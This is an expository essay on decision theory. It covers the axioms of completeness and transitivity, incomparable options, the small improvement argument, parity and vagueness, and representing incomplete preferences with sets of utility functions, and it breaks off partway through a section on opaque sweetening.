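# Completeness and transitivity of preferences when options are incomparable

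## What do completeness, transitivity, asymmetry and negative transitivity require?

Decision theory studies how people choose and how they ought to choose. Most of it starts from preferences, such as a person's preference for tea over coffee. The standard theory assumes that a person can compare any two options, and that these comparisons are consistent enough to be represented by assigning each option a single number, its utility. Economists make this assumption about shoppers and investors, and engineers make it about the people whose preferences an AI system has to learn.

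Completeness is a strong assumption. A person choosing between two careers, or two cities to live in, may find neither option better and still be unwilling to call them equal. Such options are incomparable for her (many philosophers say "incommensurable"). Whether her preferences are irrational, and what goes wrong when a theory or a machine handles them like any others, depends on a few axioms. Theorists state these axioms in two different ways, and the difference matters more than it first appears.

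### Preference and choice

A preference is an attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another, and the description does not mention choosing. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) point out in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that you can have preferences among the pictures in a museum you will never visit, or about what you would have done had you lived 3,000 years ago. A choice, by contrast, is an event in which a person takes one thing and leaves another.

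The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice alone, without reference to mental attitudes. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the idea still appeals because outsiders can observe only what people choose. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, apply it to an AI assistant that has to learn what a person wants. In their set-up, the person prefers x to y if she selects only x when offered just those two. She may also select both, so she doesn't have to decide between them. If she had to select exactly one, her choice would be weaker evidence of her attitude. Someone who accepts one of two jobs because both deadlines fall on Friday may not prefer it to the other.

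To reason about preferences, theorists write them as a binary relation, which is just a record of which ordered pairs of options stand in a given relationship. Three symbols are enough:

- x ≻ y: the person ranks x above y (strict preference).
- x ≽ y: the person ranks x at least as high as y (weak preference).
- x ∼ y: the person ranks x and y as exactly equal (indifference).

Rubinstein (2012), in *Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory*, imagines collecting a person's preferences with a long questionnaire. For each pair of options x and y, the respondent ticks one of three boxes: "I prefer x", "I prefer y" or "I am indifferent". He then lists the answers he has ruled out, the first of which is "They are incomparable". He acknowledges that ruling it out is an assumption of the theory, built into the design of the questionnaire before any axiom is stated.

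### Three job offers

Suppose a person has three job offers and cares about two things, say income and free time. She scores each offer on both.

| Offer | Income | Free time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 |
| A+ | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| B | 2 | 6 |

She prefers one offer to another only if it is better on both values. A+ is the same job as A with slightly more income and free time, so A+ ≻ A. She has no preference between A and B, since A offers more income and B more free time. She has no preference between A+ and B for the same reason.

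Osborne and Rubinstein call this type of procedure a unanimity rule. Their example is a parent who takes several children's wishes into account. The worked solutions to *Problem Set 1*, an exercise sheet for Rubinstein's lectures, apply this example to a family holiday, where the parent prefers one destination to another only when all the children do. In the job example, the two values correspond to the children.

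### The four axioms

Two of the axioms are usually stated for weak preference and two for strict preference.

*Completeness* requires weak preference to relate any two options x and y, so that x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. This means that either x is strictly preferred, y is strictly preferred, or the two are exactly equal. Someone who prefers the taller of any two basketball players satisfies the axiom, because any two heights can be compared. The person with the job offers violates it if she ranks neither offer at least as high as the other.

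Gaps like hers can have different causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that more information or reflection would close in exactly one way, gaps that a person could close in several ways, and gaps that nothing would close. Its example of the last kind is a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

*Transitivity* also concerns weak preference. It requires that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Height satisfies this too. So does the job-offer rule, if we read "at least as high" as "at least as good on both values". If one offer matches or beats a second on both values, and the second matches or beats a third on both, then the first matches or beats the third on both. A majority rule can violate transitivity. Suppose a person ranks three flats by rent, light and distance from work, and prefers whichever flat wins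 on two of the three counts. The order is a, b, c on rent; b, c, a on light; and c, a, b on distance. Flat a beats b on rent and distance, b beats c on rent and light, and c beats a on light and distance. Her preferences cover every pair but form a cycle, so a relation can be complete without being transitive. The job-offer rule shows that transitivity doesn't imply completeness either.

People often violate transitivity. Osborne and Rubinstein report on an online questionnaire with 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages. By April 2018 about 1,300 people had answered it, and only 15% had no violations. The median respondent had six inconsistent triples out of a possible 84. Some violations came from wording. Two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris with the features listed in a different order. Almost everyone said they were indifferent between the two, yet a quarter of the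 respondents compared them inconsistently with a third package. People tend to be embarrassed and change their answers when someone points out a cycle in their preferences. That is some reason to think they accept transitivity as a standard but fail to meet it, though it doesn't prove that they ought to accept it.

*Asymmetry* requires that if x is strictly preferred to y (x ≻ y), then y is not strictly preferred to x. The relation "taller than" is asymmetric, but "brother of" is not, since two brothers are each the brother of the other. Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) calls asymmetry an "obvious" condition (the quotation marks are Fishburn's), and it is hard to see how anyone could deny it for preferences held at a single moment.

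Asymmetry is less safe to assume for preferences inferred from behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* sets out the usual rule that a shopper who buys one bundle when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the one she bought. Suppose apples cost 2 and oranges 1 on Monday, and she buys two apples and an orange for 5 when one apple and two oranges would have cost 4. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys one apple and two oranges for 5 when Monday's bundle would have cost 4. By this rule, she strictly prefers each bundle to the other. Economists deal with this by requiring that choices never conflict in this way, a condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference. But she may never have had a preference between the two bundles.

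*Negative transitivity* requires that if x is preferred to y (x ≻ y), then any third option z is worse than x (x ≻ z), better than y (z ≻ y), or both. For example, if Ann is taller than Bob, then anyone else is shorter than Ann, taller than Bob, or both. The name comes from an equivalent way of stating the condition: if x is not preferred to z, and z is not preferred to y, then x is not preferred to y.

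Fishburn uses a funding decision to show how negative transitivity can fail. Suppose you think about $1,000 is the right amount to give a project, and you like an amount less the further it is from $1,000 in either direction. You therefore prefer $955 to $950, but you may have no sure preference between $1,080 and either of these. Then you don't prefer $955 to $1,080, or $1,080 to $950, yet you do prefer $955 to $950, which violates negative transitivity. The job offers violate it in the same way, with B as the third option. Fishburn comments that assuming negative transitivity means crediting people with "a rather uncanny power of preferential judgment".

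When strict preference is asymmetric, negative transitivity is a stronger condition than ordinary transitivity. If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then negative transitivity, applied to x ≻ y with z as the third option, gives x ≻ z or z ≻ y. Asymmetry rules out z ≻ y because y ≻ z, so x ≻ z. The converse fails because strict preference among the job offers is asymmetric and transitive but not negatively transitive.

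### Two starting points

A theorist can start with weak preference (≽) and assume that it is complete and transitive, as Rubinstein's textbooks do. Strict preference, x ≻ y, is then defined as x ≽ y but not y ≽ x, and indifference, x ∼ y, as both x ≽ y and y ≽ x. Alternatively, a theorist can start with strict preference and assume that it is asymmetric and negatively transitive. Fishburn does so partly for technical reasons and partly because he believes people naturally think in terms of preferring one thing to another. The economist David Kreps also started with strict preference in 1990.

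Textbooks often say that the two theories are equivalent. The claim is correct given a particular bridge between them:

x ≽ y if and only if not y ≻ x.

"x is at least as good as y" means "y is not strictly preferred to x". The proof follows the solution to *Problem Set 1* and has four short parts. The first two start from a strict preference that is asymmetric and negatively transitive.

1. Weak preference is complete. By asymmetry, x ≻ y and y ≻ x cannot both hold. If y ≻ x fails, the bridge gives x ≽ y. If x ≻ y fails, it gives y ≽ x. At least one of them fails, so at least one weak preference holds.

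2. Weak preference is transitive. Suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z, but not x ≽ z. By the bridge, z ≻ x. Negative transitivity, with y as the third option, gives z ≻ y or y ≻ x. But y ≽ z excludes z ≻ y, and x ≽ y excludes y ≻ x. So the supposition was false.

The other two instead start from a complete and transitive weak preference and use it to define strict preference, so that x ≻ y means "not y ≽ x".

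3. Strict preference is asymmetric. If both x ≻ y and y ≻ x held, then neither y ≽ x nor x ≽ y would hold, and completeness excludes that.

4. Strict preference is negatively transitive. Suppose x ≻ y, and suppose some z is neither worse than x nor better than y. By the bridge, z ≽ x and y ≽ z. Transitivity gives y ≽ x, which contradicts x ≻ y.

Converting between ≽ and ≻ and then back also returns the original relation, so weak and strict preference relations correspond one to one. Under this conversion, ≽ is complete exactly when ≻ is asymmetric, and ≽ is transitive exactly when ≻ is negatively transitive.

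The first match, between asymmetry and completeness, should look suspicious because asymmetry is nearly trivial, while completeness is a large and disputed claim about people.

If a person does not rank x and y, then neither x ≻ y nor y ≻ x holds. The bridge between strict and weak preference turns "not y ≻ x" into x ≽ y, and "not x ≻ y" into y ≽ x. Together these imply x ∼ y, meaning that the options are exactly equal. Every unranked pair therefore becomes a tie, whatever the person's reason for not ranking it. For the job offers, the bridge yields A ∼ B, even though she has not said that they are equal.

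Rechenauer (2008), in *On the non-equivalence of weak and strict preference*, objects that the textbook proof cannot count as deriving completeness, because the definition connecting the two relations already implies it. With a weaker connection, the equivalence fails. Suppose one person regards x and y as exactly equal and another finds them incomparable. Neither person strictly prefers one option to the other, so both have the same empty strict preference relation, which is trivially asymmetric and negatively transitive. Yet the first person's weak preference is complete and the second person's is not. Rechenauer concludes that weak preference is the more fundamental relation. The argument is persuasive for anyone interested in incomparability, since ≽ holds in both directions when two options are equal and in neither when they are incomparable, whereas ≻ is the same in both cases.

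Fishburn, who defines indifference as the absence of strict preference, lists three ways it can come about: the person feels no difference between the options, she is unsure which she prefers, or she considers them incomparable. His definition gives all three the same symbol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preference Logic* (2025) describes an earlier distinction, drawn by the logician Sören Halldén, between two senses of "equally as good as". In the negative sense, the phrase means only that neither option is better. In the positive sense, it means that whatever is better than one is better than the other, and whatever is worse than one is worse than the other. Fishburn's definition captures only the negative sense. Adding the axiom of negative transitivity guarantees that the two senses coincide, which is much of why the axiom is so demanding.

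### From rankings to numbers

The axioms let theorists represent preferences with a utility function, a rule u that gives each option a number so that x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y). If the set of options is finite, u(x) can be the number of options that x is preferred to.

Suppose first that x ≻ y. Because strict preference is transitive, x beats every option that y beats. x also beats y, while y does not beat itself, so x beats more options than y and u(x) > u(y). Now suppose that neither is preferred to the other. If x beats some option z, negative transitivity implies that x ≻ y or y ≻ z. Since x is not preferred to y, y must beat z too. The same argument holds with x and y swapped, so they beat exactly the same options and u(x) = u(y). Therefore u(x) > u(y) exactly when x ≻ y.

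Suppose a person ranks four options as a ≻ b ∼ c ≻ d. Counting how many options each one beats gives 3, 1, 1 and 0. Osborne and Rubinstein instead remove the worst options first, then the worst of what remains, and give each option the number of the round in which it is removed. That gives 3, 2, 2 and 1. They note that 5, −1, −1 and −17 also represent this ranking. All three sets of numbers convey only the order, so the gap of 16 between −1 and −17 does not mean that the person dislikes d intensely.

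Asymmetry and negative transitivity are also necessary for a single utility function to represent a preference, because "greater than" on numbers satisfies both conditions. In the job example, scoring each offer by how many others she prefers it to gives A+ a score of 1 and the other two 0. These scores rank A+ above B and A equal to B, but she accepts neither ranking. No other single utility function would represent her preferences, although a set of several might.

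When there are infinitely many options, a ranking can satisfy the axioms even though no utility function represents it. The standard example, due to the economist Gérard Debreu, orders the points of a square by their first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties. This ranking is complete and transitive. But a utility function would have to give each vertical line its own interval of numbers, with no overlaps. Each interval would contain a fraction, and there are more vertical lines than fractions, so no such function exists.

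Expected utility theory extends this to lotteries, which are options whose outcomes depend on chance. The utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and the person prefers the lottery with the higher average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given and showed which conditions on preferences among lotteries make this formula valid. Leonard Savage derived the probabilities from preferences as well. Both sets of axioms include completeness (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017, *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*), and for Savage it is part of the first axiom. This extension also makes differences between utilities meaningful. Suppose the worst outcome has utility 0, the best has utility 1, and the person finds a middling outcome exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best with a 30% chance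 of the worst. Then the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7. To assign utilities this way, she has to name the exact percentage at which she is indifferent, so she must be able to compare the middling outcome with every such gamble.

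## How do incomparable options differ from equal ones, and which axioms do they break?

When a person has no preference between two options, she may value them equally or be unable to rank them. One way to find out is to improve one option slightly and ask her again. If she valued them equally, even a tiny improvement should make her prefer the improved option, so if she still has no preference, she did not value the original two equally.

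The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small improvement argument in *The possibility of parity* (2002). *Incommensurable Values*, Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the idea to 1954, when Leonard Savage hinted at it. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce presented a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, and the philosopher Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. These versions concern what a person prefers. In the 1980s Derek Parfit, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joseph Raz applied the same reasoning to which option is better, whatever anyone prefers. Raz's example is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but that seems wrong.

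### The test on the job offers

The person with three job offers prefers A+ (income 6.1, free time 2.1) to A (6, 2), and has no preference between either of them and B (2, 6). Suppose A and B were equal for her. A+ is at least as good as A, and A would be at least as good as B, so by transitivity A+ would be at least as good as B. If B were also at least as good as A+, then A, which is as good as B, would be at least as good as A+, contradicting her preference for A+ over A. She would therefore have to prefer A+ to B. Since she doesn't, A and B are not equal. The argument also works if we make B slightly worse instead of improving A, and *Small amendment arguments* identifies three variants that all yield the same conclusion.

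Her strict preference is still asymmetric and transitive, but completeness and negative transitivity fail. Negative transitivity fails because she has no preference between A+ and B, or between B and A, yet she prefers A+ to A. For the same reason, "no strict preference" is not transitive.

An economist who records every unranked pair as a tie will describe her differently. Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *How vague can one be?*, write a ∼ b whenever a person prefers neither option. In that notation A+ ∼ B and B ∼ A, but not A+ ∼ A, so her indifference looks intransitive, although she has never been indifferent between any two of the offers. The choice of notation reverses the result for three of the properties:

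| Property | Unranked pairs recorded as gaps | Unranked pairs recorded as ties |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | fails | holds |
| Transitivity of weak preference (≽) | holds | fails |
| Transitivity of indifference (∼) | holds | fails |
| Asymmetry of strict preference (≻) | holds | holds |
| Negative transitivity of strict preference (≻) | fails | fails |

So her three answers show that she cannot satisfy both completeness and transitivity, but they do not refute completeness by themselves. People who use the small improvement argument reject completeness because they assume transitivity.

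A person who fills gaps in her preferences with a tie-breaker can also create a real cycle. Manzini and Mariotti describe someone who judges by fairness first, and by efficiency only where fairness gives no ranking. In the job example, suppose A arrived first, then B, and then A's firm raised its offer to A+. Whenever the two values disagree, she chooses the earlier offer. She then prefers A to B, B to A+, and A+ to A, even though each criterion is transitive on its own.

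### Differences too small to notice

There are good reasons to give up the transitivity of indifference in some cases. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, gave it up because people cannot discriminate perfectly between utilities. His example is someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Suppose she has 401 cups in a row, the first with one cube and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the cup before it, so that the last has five. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she prefers the first.

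Luce gave axioms for preferences of this kind, called semiorders, and showed that they amount to a utility scale with a "just noticeable difference". In the simplest version, x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + t, where u is a utility function and t is a threshold. Argenziano and Gilboa note in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* that researchers have studied such thresholds since the mid-19th century, and that a threshold alone makes indifference intransitive.

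Suppose the coffee drinker notices only differences of more than half a cube. She prefers a cup with 1 cube to a cup with 1.8, and has no preference between either of them and a cup with 1.4. Her preferences follow the same pattern as those over A+, A and B. With only three options, an observer cannot tell the two cases apart, even though the cups all lie on one scale and the job offers don't.

A fourth option lets the observer rule out a single scale with a threshold. Suppose the job seeker also has an offer B+, which improves B to an income of 2.1 and free time of 6.1. She prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but she does not prefer A+ to B or B+ to A. No single scale with a threshold can produce these answers, because one of A and B must be at least as high on the scale as the other. If it is A, then u(A+) > u(A) + t ≥ u(B) + t, so she would have to prefer A+ to B. If it is B, the same reasoning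 makes her prefer B+ to A. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) describes the same pattern in trades of fruit. A consumer may not rank gaining three apples for two oranges against gaining three oranges for two apples, and adding a fourth apple to the first trade or a fourth orange to the second need not produce a ranking.

Manzini and Mariotti argue that a rational person's choices should pass this four-option test. They assume that a person can't compare two options exactly when she prefers to keep both open. They consider this a matter of logic when preferences are inferred from choices, because the only alternative to choosing is to postpone. But a job seeker may be unable to rank two offers and still hate waiting. Manzini and Mariotti accept that this can happen when preferences are understood as attitudes. Their example is a man who can't decide whether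 a cheap or an expensive dinner is better for a first date, and would rather settle on either than spend the film worrying about it. The premise is also odd for true ties, since someone who finds two options exactly equal gains nothing by postponing, and their notation doesn't distinguish ties from incomparability. So the job seeker's answers don't show that she has made an error.

### Sartre's student and plain incompleteness

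A student of Jean-Paul Sartre could not decide whether to join the Free French in England and fight the Nazis or stay and look after his elderly mother. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies the small improvement test to him. If the two options were equal for him, learning that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought would make him prefer to go. He would still have no preference, so the options were not equal for him, though philosophers disagree about why.

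On the simplest account, neither option is better, they are not equal, and completeness is false. The economist Robert Aumann defended this possibility in 1962, in a passage that Lederman quotes. He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. He thought several of the axioms described people inaccurately, but completeness was the one he also found hard to accept as a standard of rationality, because he could not see why rationality should require a definite preference between every two lotteries. It is easy to agree with him if a preference is an attitude and not just a record of what someone picks, since most of us have no attitude about most pairs of lotteries.

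Aumann's doubt is about preferences, while Raz made a stronger claim about value. People who are offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month are typically indignant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz explains this indignation by a belief that companionship and money cannot be compared, and he thinks a person without this belief is incapable of companionship. He does not say that companionship is worth more than money, because that would mean anyone who took the money was acting against reason.

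Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, replies that incomparability is symmetric, so if friendship is incomparable with money, money is incomparable with friendship. But people's attitudes are lopsided. Someone who would never sell a friend might happily give up money to gain one, which looks like an emphatic ranking of friendship above money. The reply seems right to the extent that people do feel this way, but it doesn't apply to the lawyer and the clarinettist, or to the student, because those cases involve no lopsided attitude.

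The more serious worry about plain incompleteness is practical. If no positive relation holds between the two options, it is hard to see what could justify the student in choosing either. One answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with the economist Amartya Sen, is that a choice is justified as long as no available option is better. On this view, the student may go to England or stay at home. Chang finds this too permissive and thinks a justified choice needs such a relation.

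### Parity

Chang calls a relation positive if it describes how two options stand to each other. "Better" is positive, but "not better" isn't, because it leaves open whether the option is worse or equal. She also holds that every comparison is made in some respect, so two careers may be comparable for financial security and incomparable for well-being. She calls options incomparable only if no positive relation holds between them. This is narrower than the usual use, in which two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equal.

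The narrower use leaves room for a fourth relation, which Chang calls parity. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither was more creative than the other, and their fields are so different that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Still, it seems possible to compare them. She supports this with what she calls the chaining argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains:

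1. Imagine a series of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart.
2. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, since Mozart is better.
3. Between two very different items, a small difference in one respect cannot turn comparability into incomparability.
4. So Mozart is also comparable with the second-to-last sculptor, and with the one before, and so on up to Michelangelo.

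Since none of the three familiar relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, a fourth must.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument works like the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. He thinks the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with", a problem Chang saw and tried to answer. *Parity and Comparability* objects instead that the argument's third step begs the question.

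The job offers support the second objection. If A's income falls in steps of 0.1 while its free time stays at 2, the person has no preference between A and B as long as A's income is at least 2. At 1.9, B is better on both values and she prefers it. A difference of 0.1 in one respect separates a ranked pair from an unranked one, yet her rule is coherent. Chang could correctly answer that no one judges creativity by such a crude rule. But then the third step is a substantive claim about creativity, and someone who believes in plain incompleteness has no reason to grant it.

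Parfit came to a similar view by thinking about a literary prize. In his example, neither a poet nor a novelist deserves the prize more than the other, and a slightly better poet need not deserve it more than the novelist either. He called the first poet and the novelist roughly equal, and insisted that they would still be only roughly equal even if we knew all the facts and our concepts were not vague.

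If the student's two options are on a par, they still violate completeness, because the axiom requires one of them to be at least as good as the other and neither is. Parity is compatible with the weaker idea that any two options stand in some positive relation. Using only ≻ and ∼, however, we cannot distinguish parity from plain incompleteness.

### Vagueness

The philosopher John Broome thinks that the word "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Some men are clearly bald, some clearly are not, and for others it is neither true nor false that they are bald, even if we count every hair. On his view, the student's options are a similar borderline case, and it is indeterminate whether going to England is better, worse or equally good.

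The job offers show how this fits the small improvement test. Suppose what matters is a weighted average of income and free time, with weights w and 1 − w. Then A scores 2 + 4w and B scores 6 − 4w, so A is better if w is above 0.5. Now suppose our concept of a good job only settles that w is between 0.4 and 0.6. A+ scores 2.1 + 4w, which beats A for every weight. But it beats B only if w is above 0.4875, which is still within that range, so it remains indeterminate which of A+ and B is better.

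Under every exact weight, one of any two offers is better or they are equal. Completeness therefore holds on this account: it is true that A is better, B is better or they are equal, even though none of the three is true by itself. The small improvement argument assumes it is *false* that either option is better, but we can't assume this if the matter is vague. Espinoza makes this objection in *The small improvement argument* (2008), and it is hard to answer. When we say that neither career is better, we may only mean that we can't truthfully call either one better.

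Broome argued that vagueness and incomparability cannot both exist, and since vagueness obviously does, incomparability doesn't. His proof depends on his "collapsing principle": if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. In a series of ever better versions of A, the early ones are worse than B and the late ones are better than B. If there is a zone of incomparable versions in between, its upper edge is presumably vague. For a version near that edge, it is false that B is better and indeterminate whether the version is better than B. By the principle, that version is better than B, so it wasn't a borderline case after all. The edge would therefore have to be sharp, which few people believe.

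Many philosophers have offered counterexamples to the collapsing principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that these weaken Broome's argument. Wlodek Rabinowicz also doubts the principle, and in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* he gives a formal model that allows for both. The weights show how the two can coexist. Suppose one job is better than another only if it scores higher on every reasonable weight, and suppose it is vague whether 0.39 is reasonable, while every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 clearly is. If both of A's values rise by 0.85, the new offer beats B on every weight from 0.4 up but loses to it at 0.39. It is then false that B is better, and indeterminate whether the new offer is. The collapsing principle implies that the new offer is better, for no apparent reason.

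Chang also objects to the vagueness account. Stipulation can settle a borderline case of baldness and leave nothing to puzzle over, but it can't do that for the student's choice. Wang likewise observes that tossing a coin would seem unfitting for the student. But Wang also describes a choice between a cheaper holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. That choice may be hard in the same structural way, yet tossing a coin seems entirely appropriate. Our discomfort with the student tossing a coin may therefore come from how much is at stake, in which case it is weak evidence against the vagueness account.

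### Ignorance

On the last account, epistemicism, one option is better than the other or they are equal, but we don't know which. Andersson and Hsieh cite Forrester as a recent defender of the idea that incomparability is an appearance produced by limited knowledge. Epistemicism keeps completeness and easily explains the small improvement test. If you can't tell which of two sealed parcels is heavier, you still can't tell after slipping a coin into one of them, but you would be wrong to infer that their weights can't be compared.

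Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl make a related argument from language, that our concepts leave no room for incomparability. One could argue for this by claiming that comparatives obey a law of logic: whatever adjective we use to compare two things, at least one of them must match or exceed the other in that respect. This is more plausible for "tall", which involves a single quantity, than for "good" when several values are in play. At most, the law would constrain what we can truly say about the options, without giving the student a preference he doesn't have.

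Wang rejects epistemicism and describes it as a minority position. Suppose the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. The choice would still seem hard because he would not know how to weigh one against the other, so his difficulty is not just ignorance of the future. An epistemicist can reply that the right weighting is a further fact the student does not know, but must then explain what makes one exact weighting correct and why it is so hard to find. Broome's account needs no such explanation because it does not require a uniquely correct weighting.

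If Broome or the epistemicists are right, "better than" is complete, but the student's preferences may still be incomplete. He may be convinced that one option is better, have no idea which, and prefer neither, both before and after one of them is slightly improved. Preferences can also be complete when "better than" is not. Rabinowicz proposes that one option is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and that two options are on a par if reason permits us to prefer either. If England and home are on a par, one student could prefer England and another prefer home, and both could have complete preferences without making a mistake. Gustafsson doubts that value and preference can be separated so neatly, since he thinks Chang's argument for a fourth relation of value would, if it worked, also support a fourth kind of preference.

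## Can incomplete preferences be represented by numbers?

No single utility function can describe the job seeker's preferences, because it would have to rank one of A and B above the other or rate them equally, and she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

A single function can still record the preferences she does have. If we add up each offer's income and free time, A and B both score 8 and A+ scores 8.2. If we count income double, A scores 14, A+ 14.3 and B 10. Both functions rank A+ above A, as she does. But the first ranks A and B equally and the second ranks A above B, although she has no preference between them.

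Robert Aumann, the economist who doubted that rationality requires completeness, proved in 1962 that a function of this kind exists quite generally. He considered lotteries over finitely many outcomes, dropped completeness, and kept the other axioms of expected utility theory with a weak continuity condition. There is then a function u, calculated as an expected utility, such that:

- if x ≻ y, then u(x) > u(y);
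- if x ∼ y, then u(x) = u(y).

Neither line holds in reverse. A higher score may mean that she prefers the option, or only that she can't compare the two. The function is good enough for making a choice, because the option with the highest score is always maximal. If she preferred another available option, that option would score higher. But the function describes her preferences poorly, since someone who sees only the scores 8, 8 and 8.2 will wrongly conclude that a tiny raise would settle the matter.

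### Several utilities at once

The gap reappears if we keep her two values separate. A set of utilities U represents her preferences when

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

Two options are equal if every utility in the set gives them the same score. They are incomparable if one utility scores the first option higher and another scores the second higher. For the job offers, the two utilities are income and free time. A+ scores higher than A on both, but B scores higher than either version of A on one and lower on the other. Unlike Aumann's function, the two utilities together let us recover the preferences from the scores, including whether two options are equal or incomparable.

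When there are finitely many options and her preferences are transitive, such a set always exists. One way to build it is to list every complete ranking that respects her preferences. The job offers have three such rankings, from best to worst: A+, A, B; A+, B, A; and B, A+, A. All three put A+ above A, and for each version of A, at least one ranking puts B above it and at least one puts B below it. The first and last rankings are enough on their own. The method works in general because we can rank any unranked pair either way. Adding "x above y" to her preferences, along with everything that follows from it by transitivity, could create a cycle only if she already preferred y to x, and she doesn't. So we can keep filling gaps until the ranking is complete.

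Two utilities are not always enough. Suppose a parent is choosing among six hotels. Three have one attraction each: a pool, a beach or a zoo. The other three each have a different two of these. She prefers one hotel to another if it has everything the other has and something more. She doesn't rank the pool hotel against the beach-and-zoo hotel, so some utility must rank the pool hotel higher. That utility can't also rank the beach hotel above the pool-and-zoo hotel. If it did, it would rank pool above beach-and-zoo, beach-and-zoo at least as high as beach, beach above pool-and-zoo, and pool-and-zoo at least as high as pool, which is circular. The same conflict arises between any two of the one-attraction hotels, so each of them requires a separate utility, and she needs three.

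Finding the smallest number of utilities is hard for a computer as well. Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that even deciding whether three are enough is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of options grows. This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn several utilities from data, as the AI assistant in Benavoli and colleagues' set-up might have to.

A set of utilities exists even for infinitely many options. For each option z, we can include a utility that gives 1 to every option she ranks at least as high as z and 0 to the rest. But this set may be infinite and its utilities may have jumps, so theorists have looked for conditions that guarantee a finite set or continuous utilities. In 2002, the economist Efe Ok gave some for options that involve no risk. He showed that a finite set of utilities can represent preferences if, roughly, there is a limit on how many options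 can all be incomparable with one another.

In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok extended the approach to lotteries. Their main axiom is independence, which requires that a person rank lottery f at least as high as g exactly when she still does after mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. They proved that a transitive preference over lotteries satisfies independence and continuity if and only if it can be represented by a set of continuous utilities, meaning that f ≽ g exactly when f has at least as high an expected utility as g under every utility in the set. The set may have to be infinite. The theorem assumes that the prizes form a compact set, which for offers scored on two values means that the scores lie in a bounded range that includes its edges.

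Adding a utility to a set can remove rankings of sure options but never create them. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, measure how incomplete different people's preferences are and show how greater incompleteness appears in such representations. Some additions, however, change no preferences. If one lottery is better than another on both income and free time, it is also better on any weighted average of the two, so we can add all these averages to the set. Different sets can therefore represent the same person's preferences, which matters once she has to choose.

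### Two rules for choosing

With one utility function, a person picks the option with the highest score. With several, she could follow either of two rules. The *maximality rule* keeps every option that no other option beats on all utilities. It fits Sen's view that a choice is justified if nothing available is better, and the statistician Peter Walley favoured a version of it for choices under uncertainty. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which keeps only the options that are best on at least one utility.

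Suppose the job seeker has offers A and B, a mediocre compromise C and a bad offer D.

| Offer | Income | Free time | Maximality rule | Levi's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | keeps | keeps |
| B | 2 | 6 | keeps | keeps |
| C | 3 | 3 | keeps | drops |
| D | 1 | 1 | drops | drops |

C has more free time than A and more income than B, so neither beats it on both. But it is best on nothing.

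It may seem harsh to drop an option for being a compromise. If we replace C with an offer E that scores 5 on both values, Levi's rule drops E too, although many people would like it best. This happens because we used only two utilities. If we add the plain average of income and free time, E scores 5 on it while A and B score 4, so the rule keeps E, even though her preferences are the same as before. Levi's rule therefore depends on which set of utilities we use to represent her preferences, whereas the maximality rule depends only on the preferences themselves.

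We can avoid this by always including every weighted average. C still fails, because at any weighting either A or B scores at least 4 and C scores 3. A fair coin flip between A and B also beats C on both values, averaging 4 on each. More generally, when there are finitely many options and utilities, an option is not best at any weighting exactly when some lottery over the other options has a higher expected score on every utility.

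Whether she should rule out C depends on why her preferences are incomplete. If her trade-off between income and free time is vague, as Broome would say, then every way of making it precise makes some other offer better than C, so taking C looks like a mistake. But if there is no trade-off to make precise, she prefers neither A nor B to C, and to rule out C she would have to prefer a coin flip between A and B to C without preferring either job on its own. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes sense.

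### Opaque sweetening

*Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) starts with the pattern of A, A+, B and B+, in which no small improvement settles the choice between A and B. Suppose the job seeker can have one of two tickets, and a fair coin toss determines which job each ticket brings.

| Ticket | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
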